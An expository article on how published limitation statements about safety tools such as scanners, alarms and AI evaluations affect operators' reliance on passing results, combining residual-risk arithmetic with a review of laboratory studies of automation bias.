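# Does Publishing a Safety Tool's Known Failure Modes Change How Operators Rely on It?

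## Reliance on a safety tool, and what a passing result should mean

A safety tool is a device, program or test that checks for a hazard or fault and reports whether it found one. Smoke alarms, malware scanners, aircraft collision warnings and medical screening tests are familiar examples. Newer examples from artificial intelligence (AI) are evaluations, which test a model for dangerous abilities or behaviour, and monitors, which flag anything suspect that a model writes or does. All of these tools sometimes give wrong answers. Their makers often know a good deal about when this happens, and many publish what they know in manuals, help pages, test reports and research papers.

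The effect of such publication on the people who use the tools is less clear. In this field, an operator is anyone who acts on a tool's output, such as a pilot, a radiologist, a security analyst, or a manager who decides whether a product can be released. Operators who read about a tool's failure modes (the known ways in which it gives a wrong answer) might check more carefully where the tool is weak. They might also become reluctant to use a tool that is nearly always right, or they might not change their behavior at all.

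The difficulty is greatest with a passing result, meaning an output that reports no problem, such as an alarm that stays silent, a clean scan, a negative test or a passed evaluation. People investigate when an alarm goes off, so they usually discover a false alarm soon afterwards. A wrong passing result can stay hidden for a long time because it gives nobody a reason to investigate.

Suppose an office worker receives a password-protected compressed folder by e-mail and runs a virus scanner on it. The scanner reports "no threats found", but it cannot open the folder, so it has checked none of the files inside. The maker may explain this on a help page. A worker who has read that page and remembers typing in a password knows that the result is very weak evidence that the files are safe. A worker who has not read it opens the files, because the message is the same as for a folder that the scanner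 read in full. Malware inside locked folders is a blind spot of this scanner, meaning a class of problems that the tool cannot detect or hardly ever detects.

### Errors by the tool and errors by the operator

A tool that sorts items into "problem" and "no problem" has four possible outcomes. An alarm on a real problem is a hit, and silence on a real problem is a miss. An alarm when nothing is wrong is a false alarm, and silence when nothing is wrong is a correct rejection. Doctors and software engineers tend to call a miss a "false negative" and a false alarm a "false positive". Makers can usually trade one error for the other, since a more sensitive setting produces fewer misses and more false alarms.

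An operator can catch what the tool missed, or miss what they would have caught alone, so the operator's errors need separate names from the tool's. *Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?* (Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues, 2009) uses two terms from aviation psychology. In an omission error, a person fails to act because the tool gave no prompt, despite other visible signs of trouble. In a commission error, a person follows the tool's wrong recommendation against better evidence. "Automation bias" covers both, and the phrase goes back to a study of pilots who made both kinds of error in a simulated flight. The office worker who opens the locked folder makes an omission error. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) describes another, by the crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty. The automated navigation system malfunctioned, nobody intervened, and the ship drifted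 off course for 24 hours before it ran aground.

"Complacency" is a more disputed word. Its useful sense is checking an automated system less often than its error rate warrants. In everyday use it also suggests a contented, careless person, and Alberdi and colleagues found no general agreement among researchers on what it is or how to measure it. They cite Neville Moray's objection that the term puts the blame on operators when the fault often lies in the tool. They also cite an argument by Christopher Wickens and Stephen Dixon that operators frequently know a tool is unreliable and rely on it anyway, to save their attention for other work. If Wickens and Dixon are right, a vague published warning that the tool is imperfect is of little use to such operators, because they have already taken that into account.

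Checking less is not always a mistake. Alberdi and colleagues describe what they call normative reliance, in which someone who works with a sensitive tool learns, correctly, that no prompt usually means no target, and so searches less hard where there is no prompt. This saves effort on the great majority of items. It does harm only on items in the tool's blind spot, where the user is likely to miss what the tool misses.

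### Acting on an alarm and resting on silence

*Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings* (Meyer, 2004) distinguishes two responses to a warning system, compliance and reliance. Meyer had tentatively proposed the idea in *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings* (2001). Compliance means acting on an alarm when it sounds, and reliance means taking no precaution while the tool stays silent. Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler (2012), in *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance in an Aided Visual Scanning Task*, describe reliance as the degree to which operators "dare to avoid taking precautions". Undue compliance leads to commission errors, and undue reliance leads to omission errors.

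The two responses should depend on different facts about the tool. How readily an operator should act on an alarm depends on the positive predictive value, the probability that a problem exists given an alarm. How safely an operator can do nothing depends on the negative predictive value, the probability that no problem exists given silence. False alarms lower the first value, and misses lower the second. A perfectly rational operator who learned that a scanner raises many false alarms would therefore respond less readily to its alarms, but would treat its clean results as before if the negative predictive value stayed the same.

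Inaccurate warnings can also make operators rely less on an all-clear. Wiczorek and colleagues had sixty students look for the digit 3 in blurred grids of numbers, with a red ("threat") or green ("no threat") cue before each image. In one comparison, the green cue was correct 90% of the time for both groups, so they had equal reason to rely on it. The red cue was correct 75% of the time for one group and 95% for the other. The group with the less accurate red cue gave green no weight, while the other group relied on it. Changing the green cue's accuracy did not alter how students responded to red. Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, found a similar asymmetry, with false alarms lowering both compliance and reliance, and misses apparently lowering only reliance.

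If this carries over to working life, how much people check after a tool's passing results depends partly on its false alarms. When a tool raises many false alarms, people check its passing results more than its misses alone would justify. The dangerous combination is a tool that raises few false alarms but misses many problems, because people then check less than the misses warrant. The students in the blurred-digit task also learned after every trial whether they were right. An operator who acts on a wrong passing result often doesn't find out, so people could keep trusting a tool with few false alarms for longer outside the laboratory than inside it.

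Outside research on alarms, "reliance" usually means acting on a tool's output, whatever that output is. Overreliance means accepting output that is wrong, or failing to check it when a check was worth the effort. Underreliance means rejecting output that is right, or rechecking it needlessly. Appropriate reliance means relying on the tool when it is right and not when it is wrong. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 studies that try to measure appropriate reliance on AI advice, and they argue that counting how often people agree with a tool does not measure it. If a tool is right 95 times in 100, someone who accepts everything it produces will accept the five wrong outputs along with the 95 right ones, and so has shown no ability to tell them apart.

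### Trust on a questionnaire, reliance in behaviour

Many studies of disclosure ask people how much they trust a tool after reading about its faults. A lower score does not prove that the disclosure worked, and the standard reason is Lee and See's distinction between trust as an attitude and reliance as a behaviour. They define trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person reach their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Trust guides reliance but does not fully determine it, because time, workload and effort also affect what people do. An analyst who distrusts a scanner but has 400 files to clear by noon may still let through the files it marks as clean.

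People can follow an adviser more often than their stated trust in it would suggest. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), students answered reasoning questions and then discussed five of them with an adviser that was in fact OpenAI's language model GPT-4.5. For one group, the adviser argued for the wrong answer on each of the first four questions, and the students saw the correct answer every time. On the fifth question, 61% of them still adopted the adviser's answer. Afterwards, the same group rated the adviser's reliability at 2.5 on a seven-point scale and said they would not much trust it. The adviser's influence was smaller than the 61% suggests, because the fifth question was one the student felt unsure about and the researchers estimated that about 40% would have switched by chance. Even so, the students followed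 the adviser more often than chance would explain.

Other evidence points the same way. Patton and Wickens (2024), in *The relationship of trust and dependence*, reviewed studies that measured both trust and dependence and found that the correlation between them across people was quite low on average. Ranes, Vogl and Atchley (2025), in *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks*, gave trust questionnaires to 17 military aviators, who then worked through simulated flight tasks with optional automation. Their trust scores did not predict who used the automation, but the harder they felt they were working, the more often they accepted the system's prompts to hand over a task. Seventeen people are too few to rule out a moderate link between trust and use, so this study is weaker evidence than the review. In the interview study *Do We Know What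 They Know We Know?* (2026), students complained of shallow reasoning and invented facts in AI answers but still relied heavily on those answers. In the mammography work that Alberdi and colleagues draw on, automation bias occurred among readers who said they mistrusted the software.

Trust ratings do provide some evidence about behaviour. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people with higher scores on a trust scale followed AI advice more often, with a correlation of .425. But this accounts for about 18% of the variation in how often people followed the advice, so trust ratings are a poor substitute for observing behaviour. To learn whether a published limitation changes reliance on a passing result, somebody has to count how often operators check after the tool has reported nothing.

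### Four kinds of limitation statement

A limitation statement is any published account of a tool's errors. These accounts differ greatly in what an operator can do with them, and the virus scanner can illustrate the main kinds.

The least specific disclosure is a general warning, such as "No scanner detects every threat." Jones and colleagues told participants that the adviser "may not always be correct". Every participant read this, so we can't tell from the experiment what difference it made, but people still followed bad advice. A general warning doesn't specify how often the tool fails or where it is likely to fail. An operator who takes it seriously can only become a little more careful about everything, or decide that it applies equally to all tools and carry on.

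An error rate, such as "In tests the scanner detected 90% of malicious files," is more informative. Operators can use it in calculations if they also know what the 90% is a percentage of. If the test set contained no locked folders, the figure describes only files the scanner could read, and operators can't tell that from the number alone.

A named failure condition ties an error to a circumstance, as in "The scanner does not examine files inside password-protected folders." Even without a number, it helps operators tell which passing results deserve confidence. It could give their trust what Lee and See call high functional specificity, which means that trust follows the abilities of a tool's separate functions. Specificity is low when a person holds a single opinion of the whole system. An operator with a single opinion can only raise or lower it, while one who distinguishes between functions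 can distrust the scanner on locked folders and still trust it with ordinary documents.

The most specific kind of disclosure is a flag that appears with an individual result, such as "This folder has a password; its contents were not scanned." The operator does not have to remember a help page or notice the password themselves. Some participants in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* who saw the sources of an answer's uncertainty said that they used them to "judge when to trust the system less", which is roughly the intended effect, though a few people's remarks are weak evidence for it. A flag is possible only if the tool can detect the condition that makes its result unreliable, even though it cannot detect the problem itself. A scanner can detect that a folder has a password, but a simple spell-checker, which compares single words with a list, passes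 "form" typed for "from" and cannot mark that sentence as doubtful.

### What a passing result is worth

How much these differences matter depends on residual risk: the probability that a problem is present although the tool reported none. It is what remains when one subtracts the negative predictive value from 1. Three quantities determine it. Let *p* be the share of all items that are bad, *h* the share of bad items that the tool catches, and *f* the share of good items on which it raises a false alarm. Bayes' rule, the theorem for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, then gives

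residual risk = *p*(1 − *h*) / [*p*(1 − *h*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*)]

The numerator is the share of items that are bad and pass, and the denominator is the share of items that pass, bad or good.

The formula shows why a hit rate alone is not enough to judge a passing result. Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, ran a simulated quality check in which the better of two systems caught 87% of defective items and raised false alarms on 13% of intact ones. In the simulation, 40% of items were defective, and a passing result from that system was wrong 9% of the time. If only 5% of items were defective, a passing result would be wrong about 0.8% of the time, with the same hit rate and false-alarm rate.

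A blind spot affects *h*. Suppose an operator has 1,000 items, of which 50 are bad. The tool catches 90% of the problems it can detect and raises false alarms on 5% of the good items. But 15 of the 50 bad items belong to a class it cannot detect at all.

An operator who knows only the "90%" will apply it to all 50 bad items and expect the tool to catch 45 and miss 5. Of the 950 good items, 902.5 pass on average. The operator therefore expects 907.5 passing results, 5 of them bad, for a residual risk of 5/907.5, or 0.55%.

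The 90% applies to only 35 of the 50 bad items. The tool catches 31.5 of those and misses 3.5, and it also passes all 15 items in its blind spot. That makes 18.5 bad items among 921 passing results, a residual risk of 2.0%. The tool's true hit rate over all bad items is 63%. The published 90% is correct, but a reader who applies it to all 50 bad items underestimates the risk by a factor of more than three.

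Whether this matters in practice depends on what a check costs. Suppose a check costs $1 and always finds the problem if there is one, while an undetected problem costs $100. Skipping the check then costs, on average, $100 times the residual risk, so checking is worthwhile whenever that risk is above 1%. In general, checking is worthwhile whenever the residual risk exceeds the cost of a check divided by the loss that the check prevents. The payoff formula that Douer and Meyer use reduces to the same rule when the operator knows nothing about an item except the tool's verdict.

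The best course is to let every passing item through at 0.55%, but to check every one at 2.0%. The published blind spot therefore reverses the right decision, even though the tool and the items are the same. An operator who trusts the 90% figure expects to lose 500 units on missed problems but actually loses 1,850. Checking all 921 passing items would have cost 921 units.

The maker would not need to know the size of the blind spot exactly for the statement to be useful. With these costs, checking everything starts to pay once the blind spot holds 5 of the 50 bad items. A maker who could say only "probably at least a tenth of the bad items" would have said enough to change the decision. (Seeing no failures in testing is a different matter, since a run of zero failures puts only an upper bound on a rate.)

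So far the operator knows how many bad items the tool cannot detect, but not how to tell where they might be. Suppose now that these items all meet a condition the operator can recognise, such as arriving in a locked folder with a password. The condition covers 100 of the 1,000 items, including the 15 undetectable bad items and no other bad ones. Of the 85 good items in this group, 80.75 pass, as do all 15 bad ones, so 15 of the 95.75 passing items are bad. Of the remaining 900 items, 825.25 pass, including 3.5 bad ones.

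| Passing items | How many | Bad among them | Residual risk | Does checking pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All, if "90%" covered every bad item | 907.5 | 5 | 0.55% | No |
| All, counting the blind spot | 921 | 18.5 | 2.0% | Yes |
| Only those with the named condition | 95.75 | 15 | 15.7% | Yes |
| Only those without it | 825.25 | 3.5 | 0.42% | No |

The operator can now check about 96 passing items instead of 921. The checks cost 96 units and the 3.5 problems that still slip through cost 350, for a total of about 446, less than half the cost of checking everything. Honestly reporting the overall hit rate of 63% would have saved the operator about 930 units compared with blind acceptance, and naming the condition saves a further 475.

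Outside the named condition, the residual risk is 0.42%, lower than the 0.55% that the over-trusting reader assumed. A good limitation statement therefore gives the operator grounds to rely on the tool slightly more for most items and much less for a few. This makes the overall rate of checking a poor measure of whether the statement works. An operator who responds perfectly checks only one passing result in ten, which would look like a weak effect in a study that recorded only that rate. An operator who checked a random tenth of the passing results would have the same rate but find fewer than two of the 18.5 bad items.

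Many operators also have their own evidence, such as an odd sender or a strange file name, and can use the numbers to decide how much weight to give it. By Douer and Meyer's formula, an operator who believes the 0.55% figure should check only if the evidence is nearly twice as likely to come from a bad item as from a good one. At 2.0%, the operator should check unless the evidence is about twice as likely to come from a good item as from a bad one. Inside the named condition, the operator should check unless it is about 18 times as likely to come from a good item.

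All of this depends on operators recognising the condition when it occurs. Any affected items they overlook go unchecked, which raises the residual risk of the unchecked group. If operators recognise fewer than about two thirds of the affected items, that risk passes 1%, and the best policy is again to check everything. Operators should easily recognise enough of the affected items when the condition is "the folder asked for a password". They would not when it is "malware that uses an unusual method of concealment", because an operator who could recognise that would hardly need the scanner.

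If an operator wrongly judges that a passing item has the condition, the unnecessary check wastes 1 unit. If the operator overlooks the condition, the average loss is 15.7 units, compared with the 1 unit a check would have used. With these figures, a maker who is unsure exactly where a blind spot ends does better to describe it a little too broadly in words operators can apply than to define it precisely in words they can't.

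## Laboratory experiments with automated aids

The calculations so far assume that an operator reads a limitation statement, remembers it and acts on it. Psychologists can test that assumption in the laboratory by giving volunteers a simulated job and an automated aid, deciding in advance when the aid will fail, and recording what each person looks at before accepting its output.

### A warning, with and without a failure to back it up

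Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, compared people who had only heard that an aid could fail with people who had also seen it fail. Their 24 engineering students ran a simulated spacecraft life-support system. The system kept oxygen, pressure and temperature within range automatically, but occasionally a valve leaked or a sensor broke. An automated aid then raised an alarm, named the fault and listed the repair steps. The students could also look for faults themselves by clicking on tank levels, flow rates and graphs, each visible for ten seconds. Meanwhile, they had to write down a reading every minute and click on an icon whenever it appeared.

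Before the test, the experimenters told every student that the aid could fail and warned them to cross-check it. Half the students then practised with an aid that caught all ten training faults. For the other half, the aid missed two of the ten, and an experimenter gave feedback after each practice run to make sure they noticed the misses.

The test itself lasted 100 minutes and contained 14 faults. The aid dealt correctly with the first nine and stayed silent on the tenth. Of the students who had only the warning to go on, 80% overlooked that fault until the cabin had reached an extremely critical state. Of those who had also met misses in training, 18.2% did. (The analysis covers 23 students, since one did not follow the procedure.)

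In the two minutes before each of the first nine faults, while the aid was reporting nothing, the students who had experienced misses clicked for information about 19 times a minute, compared with 14 for the others. But the students who caught the tenth fault had not clicked measurably more than those who overlooked it, so the extra clicking may not be what helped them catch it.

The aid again gave no alert on the thirteenth fault. This time, 22.2% of the students who had received only a warning overlooked the fault, compared with 18.2% of the others. Experiencing one miss during the test had apparently taught the warning-only students to watch for faults the aid missed, which the warning alone had not done.

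Bahner and colleagues measured the effect of adding experience to a warning. Their experiment can't show whether the warning itself had an effect, because every student received it. Without the warning, students might have overlooked the tenth fault equally often, or all of them might have overlooked it.

That experience also gave the students evidence of how often the aid failed, whereas they were warned only that failures might occur. Someone who starts out considering every miss rate from 0 to 100% equally likely should, by Bayes' rule, estimate it at about 8% after watching an aid catch ten faults out of ten, and at about 25% after watching it miss two of ten. So even perfectly rational students would have differed in how hard they looked. To separate the effect of seeing a failure from the effect of the information it provides, the experiment would have needed a third group, which trained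 with the flawless aid and read that the same aid had missed two of ten faults in an earlier session.

The groups were also very small. On the tenth fault, 8 of 10 students in one group made the error, compared with 2 of 11 in the other. A gap that wide is unlikely to be due to chance, but its true size could be anywhere from about 20 to 80 percentage points. The similar error rates on the thirteenth fault, 2 of 9 and 2 of 11, are weaker evidence that the students learned from the first miss, because the true gap could still be 30 points. The drop in the first group's error rate from 80% to 22.2% is better evidence.

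The students could learn from the faults the aid missed because a missed fault soon pushed the cabin out of its safe range, and even a student who had overlooked the fault had a good chance of noticing that. Where misses stay hidden, operators could remain for a very long time in the same position as the students who had only the warning.

### Lessons that stay with one function

On the fourteenth and last fault, the aid sounded the alarm but named the wrong fault. About as many students in one group as in the other ordered the wrong repair, 74% overall. Throughout the first nine faults, both groups had looked at only about 60% of the readings they needed to verify a diagnosis. Students who had seen the aid miss faults in training watched more closely while it was silent, but they did not check its diagnoses any more than the others did.

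By the fourteenth fault, everyone had experienced two misses during the test itself, so every group had now seen the aid fail. This makes the comparison between groups less informative at that point, but it makes the 74% more striking, because people still accepted the aid's diagnosis after it had just missed two faults out of four.

Bahner and colleagues describe an earlier experiment from the same laboratory that found the same pattern in reverse. The training failures in that experiment were wrong diagnoses. Students who had met them checked later diagnoses more thoroughly than students who had only heard a warning, but they did not monitor the system more closely while the aid was silent. Such trust has high functional specificity, which Lee and See consider desirable. Here it was a drawback, because both functions could fail and the students had learned about only one.

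Distrust does spread in some experiments. In the blurred-digit task of Wiczorek and colleagues, an inaccurate red cue made students stop relying on the green one. The results may differ because the red and green cues answered the same question, whereas detecting a fault and naming it are separate tasks. If so, a maker who publishes the faults a scanner misses should not expect readers to become more careful about the scanner's names for the faults it detects.

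Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey (2010), in *Misuse of automation*, tested wrong diagnoses with far more people, using 88 engineering students and a newer version of the spacecraft simulation. They told all the students that the aid was highly reliable but not perfect, and that they should always cross-check a diagnosis before confirming it. Half of the students then met a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session. After correctly diagnosing 5 or 20 further faults, the aid gave everyone a wrong diagnosis. Nine of the 44 students who had received only the warning (20.4%) followed this diagnosis, compared with 2 of the 44 who had also met the earlier failure (4.5%).

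Experience reduced errors again, but students who were only warned did much better here, with an error rate of 20%, than in the 2008 experiment, where 74% followed the wrong diagnosis. They also checked much more, looking at 92.0% of the readings they needed in the longer sessions, compared with 97.4% for students who had experienced an early failure. Reichenbach and colleagues had admitted only students who passed a test of finding faults by hand, so their participants may have been people who knew how to check and felt able to. The two experiments differ in other ways too, and nobody has established which difference mattered. But the warnings had much the same content and the error rates were very different, so knowing that people were warned is little help in predicting how they will behave.

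Operators can also call up the right information without taking it in. Of the 11 students who followed the final wrong diagnosis, six had left out some of the readings that would have exposed it. The other five had called up all of them, but when the experimenters questioned them immediately afterwards, four seemed not to have properly taken in what was on the screen. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, call this a "looking-but-not-seeing" effect. An operator can therefore follow a limitation statement's instruction to "always verify the result" and still pass on the error. The effort of checking is unlikely to explain the effect, because students needed only two to four readings for most faults.

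In their review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) conclude that automation bias "cannot be prevented by training or instructions" and report that it affects experts as well as novices, and teams as well as individuals. If this means that the bias cannot be prevented completely, it fits the Berlin experiments, where some people made the error in nearly every condition. But the bias can be reduced substantially, since the error rate fell from 20.4% to 4.5% after a single witnessed failure. Whether written information can achieve a similar reduction remains an open question.

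### Figures instead of warnings

Other experimenters have given people numbers in place of a general warning.

In *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias* (Knocton, Hunter and colleagues, 2021), 70 people, most of them students, searched sonar images of the seabed for mines. Half of the images contained one. An automated aid drew a rectangle around anything it identified as a mine. On its cautious setting, the aid raised a false alarm on 12% of the mine-free images and missed 22% of the mines; on its less cautious setting, those rates were 24% and 10%. Both settings were correct on 83% of images. All participants heard that the aid was imperfect and saw an example of each kind of error, but only half learned which setting was on and its false-alarm rate.

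When the aid raised more alarms, the uninformed participants became more willing to report a mine, although mines were no more common than before. The informed participants' willingness barely changed, and they gave the aid higher trust ratings. However, they were no better at telling images with mines from images without. They had little to gain, since participants who had practised the task scored 84% without the aid and 81 or 82% with it.

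The disclosure also left out how often an image without a rectangle contained a mine, which is the number that matters for a passing result. From the counts in the experiment, this was 20% of the time on the cautious setting (11 of 55) and 12% on the eager one (5 of 43). On this point, the informed participants heard only that the aid might detect more mines or fewer. The false-alarm figure they heard was easy to misread. According to the script, the eager aid would raise a false alarm on 24% of "the trials", but the true share was 24% of the mine-free images, or 12% of all images. Because Knocton and colleagues measured readiness to report a mine across all images, their results can't show how people treated the images without a rectangle.

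*The Effect of Incorrect Reliability Information on Expectations, Perceptions, and Use* (Barg-Walkow and Rogers, 2016) tested how people respond when an aid's stated reliability is wrong. The aid was right 75% of the time, and different groups were told it was 60%, 75% or 90% reliable. They then used it alongside another task, over two days in one experiment and four in the other. At first, people expected the reliability they had been told. Those told 90% lowered their estimate to a realistic level after the first day, but those told 60% kept underrating the aid until the end, despite days of evidence to the contrary.

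The groups hardly differed, however, in how they used the aid. In all of them, use generally stayed level or rose as people got to know it. As in the trust questionnaires, differences in attitude were not matched by differences in behaviour. This matters to a maker deciding what to publish, because an unflattering figure did lasting damage to the aid's reputation but neither drove users away nor made them noticeably more careful. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* (2025) suggests why a low opinion might last: people expect automation to be perfect, so its errors weigh more heavily with them than its successes.

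*Not all information is equal* (Du, Huang and Yang, 2019) reports the clearest effect of a published number, and the effect depends on which number people see. Sixty students steered a simulated swarm of drones with a joystick while looking for a person in four photographs. A detector called out "Danger" if it found someone and otherwise stayed silent. The screen showed only one task at a time, so students had to leave the steering task briefly if they wanted to check the photographs when the detector was silent. Each student did 50 ten-second trials with a less reliable detector and 50 with a more reliable one. There was a person in the photographs in 30% of the trials.

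All the students worked with the same two detectors, but a third of them saw predictive values (how often an alarm is right, and how often silence is right). Another third saw the overall share of correct outputs. The rest saw the hit rate and the correct rejection rate (the share of harmless scenes that leave the detector silent). This is what they did when the detector was silent:

| Figures the students saw | Less reliable detector | Silences they left unchecked | More reliable detector | Silences they left unchecked |
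|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm right; silence right | 54%; 92% | 84% | 78%; 97% | 91% |
| All outputs right | 74% | 47% | 90% | 80% |
| Hit rate; correct rejection rate | 87%; 69% | 38% | 93%; 89% | 60% |

With the less reliable detector, students who read that its silences were correct 92% of the time checked about one in six of them. Students who instead read its hit rate and correct rejection rate checked more than three in five. The extra checks did not make them significantly better at finding people, and their steering got worse, so they had the lowest combined scores. Trust ratings did not differ between the three groups, so a questionnaire alone would not have revealed the effect.

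Du and colleagues explain the result by how directly each figure bears on the decision. When the detector is silent, the operator needs to know how likely it is that no threat is present, and the predictive value is that probability. Hit and correct rejection rates give it only when combined with the share of scenes that contain a threat, which the students had to guess. The paper gives the example of an airport scanner that catches 95% of threats and stays silent on 95% of harmless bags. If 1% of bags contain a threat, an alarm is right only 16% of the time. By the same arithmetic, about one in 1,900 of the bags on which the scanner stays silent contains a threat, which few people would guess from two figures of 95%.

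Du and colleagues treat 92% as the ideal share of silences to leave unchecked because 92% of them are correct, but the silences all looked alike before checking, so either all of them were worth a check or none was. With the less reliable detector, 2 silences in 26 hid a threat, and finding one earned at most 5 points, so a check gained less than 0.4 points on average. If leaving the steering task lost more points than that, which seems likely, the best policy was never to check a silence. The ranking of the three groups stands, but even the best-informed students were probably checking too much. Some of them told the experimenters that they checked because steering was boring and they preferred looking at the pictures.

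The experimenters also disclosed the figures under unusually good conditions. They explained each figure, had the students calculate it from an example until they got it right, and kept it on the screen throughout. Every group received figures, so the experiment ranks three kinds of disclosure but does not measure the effect of disclosure compared with no disclosure.

Older studies fit the ranking loosely. Du and colleagues review one by Bagheri and Jamieson in which people supervised an automated gauge monitor and learned that its hit rate was "slightly under 100%" or "slightly above 50%". They seemed to do no better than people in a previous experiment who had not learned the hit rate. In another study, by Wang, Jamieson and Hollands, people had to identify soldiers, and those who knew how often the aid's "unknown" label was right relied on it more sensibly. But the review also includes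 a sonar experiment in which rings showing the likelihood of a target did not improve detection, so giving people a suitable number does not always help.

An aid can also attach a number to each result to show how confident it is. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024) reports that showing people this number made them neither more accurate nor faster, and did not change their trust. Earlier experiments with graded alarms had found benefits. The paper suggests the results differed because people in those experiments had a second task, and so had more reason to use the aid's confidence level to decide what to check.

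### Explanations that raise reliance

In three studies reported in *The role of trust in automation reliance*, Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues (2003) asked people to use an automated aid to help them decide whether photographs of the terrain at Fort Sill, a US Army post, contained a camouflaged soldier. People initially considered the aid trustworthy, but after seeing it make mistakes, they distrusted it even if it was reliable. Those who had received an explanation of why the aid might err kept more of their trust and relied on it more, "even when the trust was unwarranted".

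When people have stopped trusting a good aid after seeing it make a few errors, an explanation that restores their trust corrects a mistake. But explanations seem to restore trust in bad aids too. An unexplained error could mean that anything is wrong with the tool, and explaining it makes the problem look contained, even though the tool fails as often as before.

The added reliance makes sense only if the explanation helps people recognise the results to doubt, as it does with locked folders. Suppose a maker says that the aid sometimes mistakes shadows for a human outline. Someone looking at a photograph full of shadows can't tell from this which ones the aid has misjudged, even though the explanation sounds just as informative. To find out whether the reassurance is useful, an experimenter would have to record reliance separately for items that meet the stated condition and items that don't.

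Participants in Dzindolet and colleagues' study had also watched the aid fail, so they had some distrust that the explanation could reduce. Many readers of a help page have never seen the tool make a mistake and start out trusting it. An explanation may raise their reliance less because it is already high.

Still, disclosure also made people think better of a tool in other experiments. Trust rose in the mine-detection study. In earlier work by Dzindolet and others on camouflaged soldiers, which Du and colleagues summarise, people rated an aid more favourably after learning how many errors it had made over 200 pictures. These results offer some reassurance to makers who worry that honest figures will scare customers off, but less to anyone who hopes that publication alone will make users careful.

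### Described risk and experienced risk

People respond differently to a risk they have read about than to one they have experienced. Psychologists call this the description-experience gap. The term comes from experiments with gambles, in which people who read the odds tend to give a rare loss too much weight for its probability, while people who learn the odds by playing tend to give it too little. *The description-experience gap in the effect of warning reliability* (Chen, Xiong and colleagues, 2016) applies the term to phishing warnings.

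Part of that second tendency follows from arithmetic. Suppose a tool misses 5% of the problems it should catch. After 20 such problems, an operator has a 36% chance of having seen no misses (0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36). If the tool misses only 1%, the chance is 82%. Most operators of a good tool will therefore have seen no misses, and the few who have will take the risk much more seriously. This assumes that operators find out about every miss, and if they don't, even more of them will think the tool has never failed.

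The Berlin study compared two kinds of experience, both of which followed the same description of the aid, which gave no numbers. One group of students then saw the aid catch ten faults without error, which gave them a reason to discount what they had read. The other group's experience was also far from typical, because the experimenters had put two misses into a sample of ten. The first group was less cautious. This seems to contradict the gambling results, which predict more caution from people who have only a description, but the flawless run had given these students experience as well.

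If a warning loses its effect while an aid performs without error, it should lose more over a longer run. Reichenbach and colleagues could test this because half of their students saw 5 correct diagnoses before the final wrong one and half saw 20. Among students who had not previously seen the aid fail, 27.3% followed the wrong diagnosis after the short run and 13.6% after the long one. This difference is in the opposite direction from the one expected and is well within chance. Students' trust ratings rose as the aid kept succeeding, but they did not check less. A session of 20 faults is short compared with years at work, so these results are evidence only against a rapid decline in the warning's effect.

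A single failure, by contrast, had lasting effects. The students who met a wrong diagnosis at the start immediately trusted the aid less. Their trust recovered slowly over the next blocks but did not reach the level of the group that had seen no failure. They also kept checking more until the end of the session. Manzey and colleagues conclude that failures affect people more strongly than successes do. For operator training, this suggests planting a known miss early and making sure that everyone notices it. However, a planted miss can make failures seem more frequent than they are, as two misses in ten problems surely would for a tool that misses one in a hundred.

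However, stated figures can affect reliance even when operators also learn from experience. The drone operators learned after every trial whether they had been right, and all three groups had the same two detectors, yet the figures on the screen made a large difference to how often they checked. In Barg-Walkow and Rogers's experiment, the stated reliabilities of 60% and 90% made little difference to how people used the aid. Either of two differences between the experiments could be responsible. The drone figures stayed in view and, for one group, referred specifically to silence, whereas Barg-Walkow and Rogers gave a single number for the whole aid when they introduced it. It would be worth repeating the drone experiment with the predictive values on a sheet of paper that people read once and hand back, which is much closer to how makers publish them.

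### Rare failures, workload and student volunteers

Aids in these experiments fail far more often than most tools that people pay for. The spacecraft aid missed 2 of 14 faults in the test, the mine detector was wrong on 17% of images, and the drone detectors were wrong on 10% or 26% of trials. Experimenters need high failure rates because otherwise a two-hour session would contain no failures. But these rates also let people learn from experience much faster than they could at work. The students with only a warning caught up after one miss. With a tool that misses one problem in a hundred, the first miss could be years away, and until then a published statement may be an operator's only information about how the tool fails.

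Whether light checking is a mistake also depends on how rare failures are, since checking little is sensible when failures are very rare and each check takes a lot of effort. The Berlin experimenters set a standard for verifying a diagnosis by listing the readings that would settle it, but they had no standard for how much to check when the system raised no alarm. Nobody can say whether 14 clicks a minute was too few or 19 too many, only that the group that clicked more overlooked fewer faults. "Less watchful" is therefore a safer description of the students who received only a warning than "complacent" in the strict sense.

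Workload is a serious alternative to the explanation that people fail to absorb warnings. Parasuraman and Manzey found that complacency appears when people divide their attention among several tasks, and the spacecraft students had two side tasks. They may have understood the warning but lacked the time to act on it, as Wickens and Dixon would expect. This could explain why so many of them overlooked the first miss, but not the difference between the groups, which had the same side tasks and the same amount of time. It also doesn't account very well for the students who called up every relevant reading and then followed the wrong diagnosis, unless the side tasks had also used up the attention they needed to interpret the readings.

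Workload may determine whether disclosure helps at all. The drone operators had more useful work to do than checking for problems when the aid was silent, and a clear figure showed them that they could do that work instead. The people in the mine-detection task had nothing else to do, and the figure they received did not change their accuracy. The two experiments differ in too many other ways to establish this, but the pattern is consistent with the explanation in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*. An experiment that varied both workload and disclosure could test that explanation directly.

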